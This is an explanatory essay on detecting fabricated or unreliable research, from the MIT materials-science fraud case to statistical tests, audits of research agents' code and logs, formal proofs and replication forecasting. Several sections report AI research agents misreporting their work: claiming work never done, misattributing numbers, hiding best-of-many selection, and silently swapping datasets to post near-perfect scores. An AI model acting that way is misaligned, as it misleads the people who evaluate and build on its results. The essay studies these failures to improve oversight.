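In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at MIT, posted a paper on what happened when a large, unnamed American company gave an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a post on the blog The BS Detector by someone with a background in materials science, recounts the paper's claims that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and developed 17% more product prototypes. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize in economics,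 called the work "fantastic", and his MIT colleague David Autor said he was "floored". Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service both cited the paper.

People's tendency to be less critical of results they agree with does not easily explain the praise. Dugan and Lahart point out in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that the findings conflicted with both economists' views. Autor thought AI could narrow income gaps between workers, but the paper reported that the most successful scientists gained the most. Acemoglu doubted that AI would do much for productivity.

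The inquiry began because an outside reader knew the industry. Charles Elkan, a computer scientist in San Diego who had worked at Amazon and Goldman Sachs, thought the tool sounded too good for the date the company had supposedly introduced it. He knew of only two American materials companies that employed so many scientists, 3M and Corning, and he wondered why either would keep such a success secret. On 5 January 2025 he emailed Autor and Acemoglu his doubts about the paper's integrity. They began to investigate and in February took the case to MIT's committee on discipline.

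In *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025), MIT said it had no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Privacy rules prevented it from disclosing what its review had found. Corning and 3M later told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had not run the experiment or shared any data with Toner-Rodgers. He told fellow students that the data were real, but that he had faked an agreement to use them after the company wanted to pull out.

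The BS Detector lists several clues in the paper, including clear and statistically significant results on almost every question. The company's scientists were also spread unusually evenly across very different materials, and a single measure of similarity supposedly worked for all of them, although metals and polymers are hard to compare in this way. Most of these clues would have meant more to a materials scientist than to the economists who praised the paper. They are also easier to see in hindsight. The blogger compiled the list after MIT's announcement, and admits to seeing the press coverage months earlier, finding the results unsurprising and not opening the paper.

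Differences between earlier drafts were another clue. Dugan and Lahart report that the number of teams the scientists worked in fell from 421 in the April 2024 draft to 221 in the September draft. The share of ideas that came from AI also fell, from more than three quarters to 57%. Honest researchers revise their numbers too, but a supervisor who had compared the drafts could have asked why the later one had 200 fewer teams.

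The most direct check would have been to ask the company. A journal can keep a data provider's name out of print and still require the author to disclose it to an editor. The editor should then find a contact at the company without relying on the author. After a complaint from Corning, a UN agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the domain corningresearch.com. Whoever controls such a domain can create convincing email addresses.

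### Statistical checks

Some invented numbers are arithmetically impossible. The GRIM test, which Brown and Heathers published in 2017, checks whether a reported average could come from the stated number of people. Suppose a paper reports an average of 3.48 from 20 people who each answered a question with a whole number from 1 to 7. The total of 20 whole numbers is a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05. A total of 69 gives 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of answers gives 3.48.

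With 20 whole-number answers, only 20 of every 100 two-decimal averages are possible, so an average made up at random would fail the test 80% of the time. With 50 answers it would fail half the time, and with 100 or more it would always pass. Averages of simulated answers also pass, because they are calculated from whole numbers. Failing the test does not prove fabrication. If 21 people answered and the author mistyped the number as 20, a correct average of 3.48 (73/21) would fail.

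A program called statcheck recalculates p-values from the other statistics that a paper reports. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study that used it to check roughly 250,000 p-values from psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. Most such errors are accidental, so an inconsistency is only weak evidence of fraud.

Other tests check for data that vary too little. In a group of 15 people, the standard deviation typically varies by about 18% from sample to sample by chance. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues, 2019) describes a misconduct case in which three such groups had standard deviations of 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65. Chance would produce values this similar only about 1.2% of the time.

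To find out how well such tests work in general, Hartgerink and colleagues paid psychology researchers to invent data. The researchers made up 39 sets of summary results on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. The team compared these with 36 real sets from a project in which many laboratories ran the same studies. A similar experiment compared 28 invented sets of raw data with 21 real ones for the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink.

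| What the test looks for | Summary results (anchoring) | Raw data (Stroop) |
|---|---|---|
| Too little variation in the spread of the data | Fairly good | Fairly good to excellent |
| Implausibly large effects | Fairly good | Fairly good to excellent |
| Too many high p-values | Poor | Not tested |
| Unrealistic relationships between variables | Not tested | Fairly good to excellent |
| Unusual patterns of digits | Not tested | No better than chance |

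The test for too many high p-values is unreliable and could harm honest researchers. When it was applied to differences between men and women, it flagged 12 of the 39 invented data sets and 6 of the 36 real ones. The failure of the digit tests also matters, because investigators have used them to look for financial and electoral fraud.

The more successful tests examined data on effects that dozens of laboratories had already studied, so the team knew what real data looked like. An evaluator will often lack this advantage, and there may be no comparable data for a new alignment result. A fabricator might also evade the tests by using a random number generator, but the two experiments gave mixed results on this. Crone (2025), in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, describes the research on such tools as largely inconsistent.

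Hartgerink and colleagues advise against running these tests automatically on large numbers of papers. To see why, suppose that 20 of 1,000 papers contain fabricated data, and that a test flags 80% of those and 10% of the genuine papers. It would flag 16 fabricated papers and 98 genuine ones, so 86% of the flagged papers would be genuine. The test would be more useful for a paper that someone already had reason to doubt.

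### Wrong numbers in papers by research agents

For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to published or recent papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine research agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups and wrote a paper on every one. An AI judge then compared the 135 papers with the agents' code and logs. It failed 114 (84%) on integrity, most often for claiming work the agent had never done or reporting numbers that contradicted its records. The agents had the integrity rules in advance.

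Newer models did better than their predecessors. GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, compared with six for GPT-5.6-Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 passed on four, while Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 passed on none.

A paper failed if it broke any one of about 18 rules, so the 84% failure rate does not mean that most of the papers were invented. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed the verdicts and found that the agents had satisfied 80% of the individual rules. The most common failure was a mismatch between paper and code. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repeat runs when there had been nine. The judge almost never found overt cheating, such as results typed directly into the code. The failure rate also depends on the judge. On a sample of 30 papers, the original judge passed six and a different AI judge passed 12.

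Alfaqeeh and colleagues then took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and traced them by hand. They set aside 45 that were not results, such as settings. Of the other 211 numbers, 158 matched the result that the paper described. Of the 53 that did not, 47 appeared in the agent's files as the result of something else, and six appeared nowhere. After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, the team estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed. In one case, a paper gave its new method a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the unmodified method used for comparison. In another case, a reported computing overhead of 1.57 matched only a log line recording a time of 1.57 seconds.

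As the log line suggests, an agent's files contain so many numbers that a wrong one will often match something by accident. When the team altered reported numbers slightly to make them false, 88% of the false values still matched an entry somewhere in the files. At that rate, about 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers would have appeared in the files even if the agents had invented all of them. Purely invented numbers would probably match less often, because the altered ones were close to real results, but the number of matches alone can't rule out invention.

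The better evidence for misattribution is that most of the numbers matched something closely related to the claim, such as the same measurement for a different method or a single run in place of an average. Many matches of that kind are unlikely to be coincidental. The six numbers that appeared nowhere were not necessarily invented, because some came from earlier papers and the agent may have calculated others without saving them. Misattribution is clearly common in these papers, but it is much less clear how rare invention is.

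The two problems can mislead a reader equally badly. If a paper credits a new method with the standard method's score, the new method may look as good as the standard one when it is worse.

A paper can also mislead even when every number in it is real and correctly labelled. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, an October 2026 study by Owen at Epoch AI, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they knew about it. Once Owen removed the selection that the rules did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

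Earlier studies also found high rates of bad results, but did not separate fabrication from other failures. In MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark cited by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent evaluation of the AI Scientist, an early system for writing whole papers, in which four of the system's seven papers contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers. These studies used different tasks and definitions, so their rates can't show whether agents now fabricate less often. AI reviewers have also approved fabricated papers.

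GRIM and statcheck would catch few of the agents' misattributed numbers, because the numbers usually come from real calculations. One paper reported an error of 0.045 for its new method, but 0.045 was the standard deviation from a different experiment. An error of 0.045 is possible, so a reader could discover the mistake only by finding the run that produced the number, which requires the agent's files.

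## Checking the code, logs, data and proofs

Checking an agent's code, run logs and raw data takes much longer than reading its paper, so an evaluator needs to know how many more errors a judge finds by checking them, and which errors the judge still misses.

### What the paper leaves out

Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this with an AI auditor. They took studies by two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist, and looked for four pitfalls:

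- Inappropriate benchmark selection: the agent tests its method on datasets that are too easy or don't suit the research question.
- Data leakage: information from the test data gets into the training.
- Metric misuse: the agent reports whichever measure looks best, even if another fits the aim better.
- Post-hoc selection bias: the agent tries many versions on the test data and reports only the winner.

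For each pitfall, the team assembled 200 studies, half of which had it. The auditor received rules for detecting that pitfall and either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code. The table shows the percentage of its verdicts that were right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Pitfall | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% |
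| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Average | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor was a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its results don't measure how well people would do. When it had only the paper, it flagged 47% of the studies that had a pitfall and 44% of those that didn't, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling the two apart. When it also had the files, it flagged 78% of the studies with a pitfall and 30% of those without.

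The study's design may explain part of the gap. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare in the agents' own work, so the team planted them, for example by editing the code to include the test data in training and changing the logs to match. If the paper stayed the same, no one could have found the leak by reading it. Real leaks are often missing from the paper too, because an agent that leaks test data by accident will describe its method as if it hadn't.

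With the 30% false alarm rate, about 60% of the auditor's flags would be wrong if 20 of 100 studies had a pitfall. But Luo and colleagues also told the auditor to justify each verdict with evidence such as a piece of code, and a person can check a piece of code much faster than a whole study.

Their other experiments show what kinds of problems the files can contain. They gave the agents a classification task and secretly mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test answers, so an honest method could score only about 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, the AI Scientist reported between 97% and 100%. It had used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, rather than training on the test data, and its papers sometimes didn't mention the change of data. A reader who didn't know about the mislabelled answers would have seen only an excellent result.

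The team also tested how the agents choose which of their experiments to report. They gave each agent's selection step five candidate studies, then reversed the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist never picked that candidate before the reversal, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory picked it 1% of the time before and 10% afterwards. Choosing by test score inflates the result, and the four candidates that the agent left out appear only in the logs.

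### When people open the files

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, had people audit papers written by their research agent of the same name. The agent wrote 166 machine learning papers in a 417-hour run, and 55 volunteers with experience of peer review wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers. The reviewers had to check each paper's claims against its code, logs and raw output for eight kinds of problem, including invented citations, fabricated results and methods that the code didn't implement.

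Reviewers formally flagged an integrity problem in 47 of the 282 reviews (16.7%). Claude Opus 4.6 then read the text of the reviews and found that 124 (44.0%) described at least one of the eight problems. Most of the difference comes from problems that reviewers considered ordinary weaknesses. For example, 64 reviews described a badly designed experiment, such as an unfair comparison, but only 22 carried a flag. Of the 22 reviews that described a method or baseline that didn't exist in the code, 20 carried a flag.

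Tang and colleagues' data can't support their conclusion that the audit reliably catches the most serious failures. Reviewers who noticed a problem reported it in 20 of 22 cases, but nobody independently established how many of the papers had such problems. The study also had no group of reviewers without the files, so we don't know how many of the 47 flags reviewers would have raised without them.

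The flags were concentrated in reviews with low ratings.

| Overall rating | Reviews | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strong reject) | 23 | 43.5% |
| 2 | 121 | 22.3% |
| 4 | 88 | 10.2% |
| 6 (acceptance threshold) | 50 | 2.0% |

This pattern may mean that the better papers had few integrity problems. It may also mean that reviewers who liked a paper checked its files less carefully, as Mahoney's referees did with results they welcomed. Part of the pattern is automatic, since a reviewer who discovers a fabricated result will lower the rating. An evaluator would most want to know which explanation applies to the 50 reviews that gave a 6, because the papers they rated are the ones somebody might build on.

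The 47 flags were spread over 39 papers, so at least 31 of those papers had a flag from only one reviewer. Some of these papers had only one reviewer, but 95 of the 140 papers had two or three. One paper received ratings of 6, 6 and 4, and only one of its three reviewers flagged a problem in its files. Reviewers with access to the same evidence can evidently find different things in it, perhaps because a repository contains far more than anyone will read and each reviewer opens different parts.

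The people who built the system also ran the study, wrote the reviewing rules and recruited the reviewers. Two of the six authors are listed as reviewers. Reviewers disclosed using a language model for 74.5% of the reviews, mostly for polishing and summarising. The study is still the best available evidence of what people do with an agent's files. A better study would plant misattributed numbers in some papers and give the files to a random half of the reviewers.

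### Running the analysis again

The simplest use of the files is reproduction, or rerunning the author's own analysis. SCORE, the large project on social and behavioural science, attempted this for 143 papers. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, called a claim precisely reproduced if every statistic came out the same. It was approximately reproduced if every statistic came within 15% of the original and any p-value within 0.05. The Center for Open Science gives these results:

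| What the analysts had | At least approximately reproduced | Precisely reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| All 143 papers | 74% | 54% |
| Original data and code | 91% | 77% |
| Data rebuilt from public sources | 38% | 11% |

The approximate standard is fairly lenient. A result with p = 0.04 that comes out at p = 0.08 can meet it, although it is no longer statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The 91% also comes from authors who were able and willing to share everything, and their work may be more careful than average.

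The 38% doesn't mean that most of the other papers were wrong. Rebuilding a dataset can mean downloading census records and repeating every cleaning step in the paper, and many papers describe these steps badly. People reproducing a study also make mistakes. In *The reliability of replications*, some teams received a study's code and others only a description of its methods and results. Teams with the code agreed with the original on both the direction of the effect and its side of the significance cutoff in 95.7% of attempts, compared with 89.3% for teams without it. Results matched to the second decimal place 76.9% of the time with the code and 48.1% without it. A failed reproduction is therefore a reason to look for the cause, which may be a mistake by the person who attempted it.

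Shared code often doesn't run. *Reproducible analytical pipelines for healthcare discrete‑event simulation* describes a political science journal's check of the code for 24 papers. Only four papers had code that ran easily and without error, and 58% had code that gave results different from the published ones. In computational physics, a team spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of seven articles and had at most partial success. Missing files and incompatible software versions caused much of the trouble.

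Research agents can avoid most of this. An evaluator can require that one command rebuild every number in the paper on a clean machine, and refuse to read the paper until it does. This would be tedious for a human author but takes an agent little extra effort. The evaluator should run the command personally, because an agent could have edited a log that reports a successful run, or written it without running anything. Saving results as they appear also helps. FARS commits each task's output to version control as soon as the task finishes, so a later change would leave a trace.

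### Why working code does not make a claim true

Rerunning a paper's code repeats any mistakes in it, so a reproduction can succeed even when the result is wrong. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* covers 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share their data and code. More than 85% of the published claims were computationally reproducible, yet about a quarter of the articles contained non-trivial coding errors.

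Suppose an agent trains a detector for deceptive answers and reports 94% accuracy. The evaluator runs the code and also gets 94%. The table lists some reasons the detector might still be much worse than it looks.

| What is wrong | How to find out |
|---|---|
| Some test answers were also in the training data | Compare the two files |
| The deceptive answers are longer, and the detector only measures length | Test it on honest and deceptive answers of equal length |
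| The model that labelled the answers often mistook errors for lies | Label a sample by hand |
| The agent tried 40 detectors and reported the best | Count the runs in the logs |

Rerunning the code would reveal none of these problems, and the last one can account for the whole result. For example, if 40 detectors would each be right 90% of the time in the long run, each one's score on a test of 225 answers will typically vary by two percentage points by chance. If these variations are independent, the best of the 40 will score about 94%. It will score 94% again when rerun on the same test, but about 90% on new answers.

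The four checks need different kinds of access and skill. An agent can easily count runs if the logs are complete. Deciding whether an answer was a lie or a mistake requires someone who understands the research question, and code review can't replace that understanding. An evaluator with two hours for a paper should probably spend some of that time reading 50 rows of raw data, since many problems with labels are obvious to anyone who looks.

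### Changing the analysis

Even correct code reflects choices, such as which cases to exclude, and reanalysis tests how much those choices affect the result. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), also part of SCORE, took one claim from each of 100 studies and gave the original data for each claim to at least five analysts, who decided for themselves how to test it. According to Goethe University Frankfurt, the project involved 457 analysts and 504 reanalyses.

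The analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses. In 24% they found no effect or an inconclusive result, and in 2% they found the opposite effect. Their estimates varied more than their conclusions did. Only 34% came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect size, and 57% came within 0.2.

According to *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study*, every analyst agreed with the original authors in about a third of the studies. If each analyst had an independent 74% chance of agreeing, all five would agree in only 22% of studies (0.74⁵). The disagreement was therefore somewhat concentrated in particular studies, as one would expect if some conclusions are solid and others fragile. Agreement from a third analyst adds less evidence than agreement from the first, but if any analyst disagrees, there is good reason to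 ask several more to check the study.

The disagreements don't seem to come from weak analysts. Colleagues checked whether the reanalyses were statistically appropriate, and experienced analysts diverged as often as others. In the study of 110 economics and political science articles, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction after robustness checks. The more experienced teams found lower robustness, perhaps because they know better which alternative analyses are likely to break a result.

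Experiments held up better than observational studies, which is encouraging for alignment research, where most empirical work is experimental. But alignment experiments also involve many choices. In a study of whether a model deceives its users, these include the prompts, the scoring rule, the number of attempts and the definition of deception. An evaluator could give five agents the question and the raw data, without the original result, and compare their conclusions with it. This costs little, but the agents should run on different models, since similar ones probably share blind spots. Changing the prompts also requires new runs of the model being studied, so part of the work would be replication rather than reanalysis.

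Few of the 504 reanalyses produced the opposite result, so a reanalysis usually weakens the original claim or leaves no claim at all. A reanalysis also keeps every flaw in the data, so if the labels in the deception dataset are wrong, five good analysts can all reach the same false conclusion.

### Automated audits

No human reviewer can read every line of code behind hundreds of AI-written papers. One option is to combine ordinary programs that run fixed checks with an AI auditor that reads the work and flags whatever looks wrong. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested one such system, CrossAudit, whose auditor normally comes from a different company than the model that did the work.

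CrossAudit requires the author to cite a source for every number, giving a file and the exact text in it, and a program checks that the number matches its source. In Dong's tests, the program flagged all 49 reports that contradicted their results files or logs, but none of the 25 in which the report, results file and log all gave the same wrong result. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and correctly identified the fault in 21.

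The program missed the 25 because it only compares files with one another, and these files agreed. Rerunning the analysis would have exposed all 25, since Dong used re-execution as the ground truth. The program would probably also pass misattributed numbers like those in the papers from *Into the Unknown*, because those numbers do appear in the cited file. But a reviewer could easily see from the quoted text which method a number belonged to.

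Dong similarly found that a program based on the data's documentation and an AI auditor each caught faulty data that the other missed. Of 140 faulty items, the program flagged 92 and the auditor 65. Together they flagged 112, including 47 that only the program found and 20 that only the auditor found, and both missed 28. The auditor flagged only 2.9% of the clean items.

Code was much harder to audit. The table gives the AI auditor's results. Code counts as flagged if the auditor objected strongly enough to block it in at least one of eight readings. The last column is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, which is the factor by which a flag should raise the odds that something is wrong.

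| Work audited | Faulty items flagged | Correct items flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General code | 30.0% | 16.0% | 1.9 |
| Scientific code, with the whole problem as the task | 87.7% | 68.7% | 1.3 |
| Scientific code, with one step as the task | 72.8% | 36.0% | 2.0 |
| Data | 46.4% | 2.9% | 16 |

The general code had already passed one set of tests and failed another that the auditor couldn't see, so the easy bugs were gone. Dong first introduced each piece of scientific code by describing the whole research problem. The auditor then flagged correct code for not solving the whole problem, though the code was only meant to carry out one step. Describing the step as the task nearly halved the false alarms but also lowered the detection rate. Evaluators should therefore measure an auditor's error rates again after changing a few sentences in its instructions.

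Reading the code more times found more faults but made each flag less informative. On general code, one reading flagged 10.7% of faulty items and eight readings flagged 30.0%. On scientific code where the task was a single step, one reading flagged 61.7% of faulty items and 19.8% of correct ones, a ratio of 3.1. With eight readings, the ratio was 2.0.

Auditors couldn't have identified some bugs from the material they had. Models from three families all missed 57 of the 110 faulty pieces of general code in every reading. Two AI raters later judged that in 44 of those cases, the instructions didn't specify what the code should do. For example, an auditor can't tell that an agent was wrong to exclude incomplete answers if nobody wrote down whether to exclude them. A precise plan written before the experiment gives human and AI auditors something to compare the code with.

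The false alarm rates may also be overstated. Dong read the flags on supposedly clean results and data and found that some pointed to real defects he had introduced by accident. The tests for the scientific code reject some correct solutions. Anyone who measures an auditor against planted errors should read its flags on the clean items before counting them as false alarms.

### Proofs that people read

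All the evidence in a mathematical proof is on the page, so a competent reader can in principle check every step without data or logs. This is some reason to expect mathematicians to agree about which proofs are valid.

In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians did. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who had accepted it did not change their minds when shown a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it.

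These mathematicians may not have overlooked anything, because people can agree that a step is true and still disagree about whether the author has to justify it. This disagreement matters less when the author is a trusted expert who could fill the gap if asked than when the author is an AI, because an AI's gap may hide a false step.

AI systems have produced convincing proofs of false statements. For *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev altered competition problems so that the statements to prove were false. GPT-5, which did best, still went along with the false statement 29% of the time. Models are much better at mathematics now and many of their proofs are right, which makes it harder to stay alert for a wrong one. Experts are likely to skim a standard construction, and the mathematician quoted by skybrian missed an error in one.

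Long proofs are especially hard to check by reading. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and each has a 99.5% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 are correct is 37% (0.995²⁰⁰). If one step is wrong, a referee who carefully checks 20 steps chosen at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Checking a sample is useful for estimating how many of a paper's citations are wrong, but it is less useful for a proof because a single false step can invalidate the whole proof.

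Partly for this reason, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires each submission for 2027 to include a video in which an author explains the work. Its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A poor video is a useful warning, since an author who can't explain the main idea probably hasn't checked the proof. A good video is weaker evidence, because people can clearly explain a false proof they believe, and an AI system can write the script. The rule also depends on a human author taking responsibility for the paper. If an agent did all the work, the evaluator could ask whoever intends to rely on the result to explain the work instead.

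### Proofs that a computer checks

Writing a proof in a language such as Lean means that nobody has to judge the steps. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, or on how confidently anyone presents it.

Computers can check even very long proofs. The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17 million lines, and a 76,000-line version followed five days later, on 25 November 2026. Computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both. The first version was enough to decide whether the hypothesis is true, but the shorter one is much more useful to people who want to learn why it is true.

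People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement takes only a few lines in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

A careless reader could misunderstand even this short statement. It excludes the point 1 because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, and Mathlib assigns the zeta function an arbitrary value at 1 that could otherwise affect the theorem. The exclusion can seem unnecessary to a reader who knows only that the zeta function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics. A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Mathlib helps by including a proof that its function equals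 the familiar series 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is greater than 1.

Other statements are easier to formalize incorrectly. In Lean, dividing a number by zero gives zero, and subtracting 5 from 3 also gives zero if both are natural numbers. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore change meaning without causing an error. The kernel still accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement, as it often did in igorrivin's experiment.

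Judges would need to check the definitions and assumptions most carefully in a theorem about AI safety. Suppose an agent proves that any system meeting three conditions never takes a forbidden action. If no system can meet all three, the theorem is true but doesn't apply to anything. If "forbidden" covers only actions on a list that the agent wrote, the theorem may establish very little. The proof also can't show that a real AI system meets the conditions. Showing that usually requires experiments, which have all the difficulties described above.

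An evaluator can test a formal statement in several ways without reading the proof:

- Ask for a concrete example that satisfies all the assumptions, and have Lean check it.
- Ask for proofs that the definitions give the right answer in familiar cases.
- Give the formal statement to someone who hasn't seen the original claim, and have them translate it back into ordinary language.
- Have Lean list the axioms that the proof uses, because an author can declare an unproved claim to be an axiom.

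The translation should be written by someone who knows both the subject and Lean's conventions. Someone who knows only the subject may overlook that Lean defines division by zero as zero, and someone who knows only Lean may translate every symbol correctly without noticing that the theorem is about the wrong thing.

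## Forecasting which findings will replicate

Replication can show whether an effect would appear again in new data, which checks on an agent's code and data can't, but it is slow and expensive. SCORE sampled claims from 3,900 papers but attempted replications for only 164 of those papers. If people could tell from reading a paper whether its findings would replicate, evaluators could save replications for the cases where they would learn the most.

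Experimenters show judges a published finding and ask for the probability that it will replicate. A separate team then runs the replication. Most of these projects count it as a success if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. This design has two advantages over planting errors in papers. The weaknesses are real, and about half of the findings replicate, so experimenters can count the replicable findings that judges doubted as well as the unreplicable ones they trusted.

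### Scoring a forecast

Classification accuracy is the simplest score. A forecast of 50% or more counts as a prediction of success, anything lower counts as a prediction of failure, and the score is the share of predictions that were right. Forecasts of 51% and 99% therefore count the same.

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the findings they give a 70% chance of replicating do replicate, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone isn't very useful. If half of all findings replicate, someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose between two papers.

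The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a forecaster separates findings that replicated from those that didn't. It is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen finding that replicated than to a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a successful replication counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the finding replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, because it is 0.5 away from either outcome. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

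For example, suppose that 50 of 100 findings replicate. Several forecasters sort the findings into the same two groups of 50. In the first group 40 findings replicate, and in the second only 10 do. The forecasters differ only in the probability of replication they give to findings in each group.

| Forecasts for the two groups | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.16 |
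| 100% and 0% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 90% and 60% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.245 |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who answers 90% and 60% knows as much about which findings are more likely to replicate as the first two forecasters do, but is too optimistic. This forecaster's accuracy is no better than a coin flip's. Real forecasters also tend to be optimistic, so the AUC is useful alongside accuracy.

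### Surveys, markets and structured discussion

In a survey, each participant gives a probability for every finding, and the organisers usually average the answers.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) describes prediction markets in which participants bet on whether findings would replicate in four large replication projects. Participants received tokens to trade with, as well as links to the original papers and the replication plans. For each finding, they could trade contracts that paid one token if the finding replicated and nothing if it didn't. Someone who believes a finding has a 60% chance of replicating should buy at a price of 0.40, for an expected profit of 0.20, and sell at 0.80. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, and the organisers read the final price as the group's probability that the finding would replicate. The markets stayed open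 for up to two weeks, and the organisers later exchanged the tokens for money according to the results.

A market with a few dozen traders might not have a seller for every buyer, so a program took the other side of each trade and set prices by a logarithmic market scoring rule. In the standard version, the price is 1 / (1 + e^(−q/b)), where q is the number of contracts the program has sold minus the number it has bought back, and b is a constant. The price is 0.50 when q is zero and about 0.73 when q equals b. A larger b makes it more expensive for one trader to move the price.

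The repliCATS project uses discussion instead of trading. Marcoci and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, describe the procedure, which they used with groups of four to six people:

1. Each member reads the claim, its main statistics and the paper.
2. Each privately gives the lowest plausible probability that the claim will replicate, then the highest, then a best estimate, with reasons. Giving the two bounds first is meant to make people think of reasons on both sides.
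3. The group sees everyone's estimates and reasons, without names, and discusses them in an online chat.
4. Each member privately revises the estimates.
5. The organisers combine the revised estimates with a formula.

The members don't have to reach a consensus, and nobody else in the group sees their final answers, so they have little reason to give in to a confident colleague.

### The first 103 findings

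Gordon and colleagues pooled the forecasts from the four projects. The table compares the accuracy of those forecasts with that of predicting the same outcome for every finding, using whichever outcome, success or failure, turned out to be more common.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Markets right | Surveys right | Better constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% | 63% |
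| Economics experiments | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Experiments in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% | 51% |

That column is a demanding standard because nobody knew in advance which constant answer would be better. The forecasts still beat it comfortably overall. In economics, however, the markets did no better than predicting success every time, and in the first psychology project the survey did worse than predicting failure every time. Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability*, a critique of that psychology project, notes that the project's markets ran in two batches and that the second did much worse than the first. The two batches combined did not perform significantly better than betting on failure every time.

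The forecasters were too optimistic. The average final price was 0.63, but only 49% of the findings replicated. As a result, a low price predicted failure much more reliably than a high price predicted success. Of the 31 findings priced below 0.50, 28 failed to replicate, as did 25 of the other 72. An evaluator who approved only findings priced at 0.50 or higher would have reduced the share of failures from 51% to 35%. Low prices may have been so reliable because optimistic traders pushed a price below 0.50 only when they had strong doubts. Gordon and colleagues also suggest that some replications in the two earliest projects were too small and missed real effects, in which case some of the high prices were right.

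The difference between the markets' 73% and the surveys' 66% could be due to chance. The markets' average error was significantly smaller (0.38 against 0.42), but mainly because market prices were further from 50% than average survey answers. When Gordon and colleagues counted each survey answer as a vote for success or failure and used the share of votes for success as the forecast, the surveys' error fell to 0.39. Surveys are cheaper and faster than markets, so they are probably the better choice for most evaluators.

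### SCORE and two other recent projects

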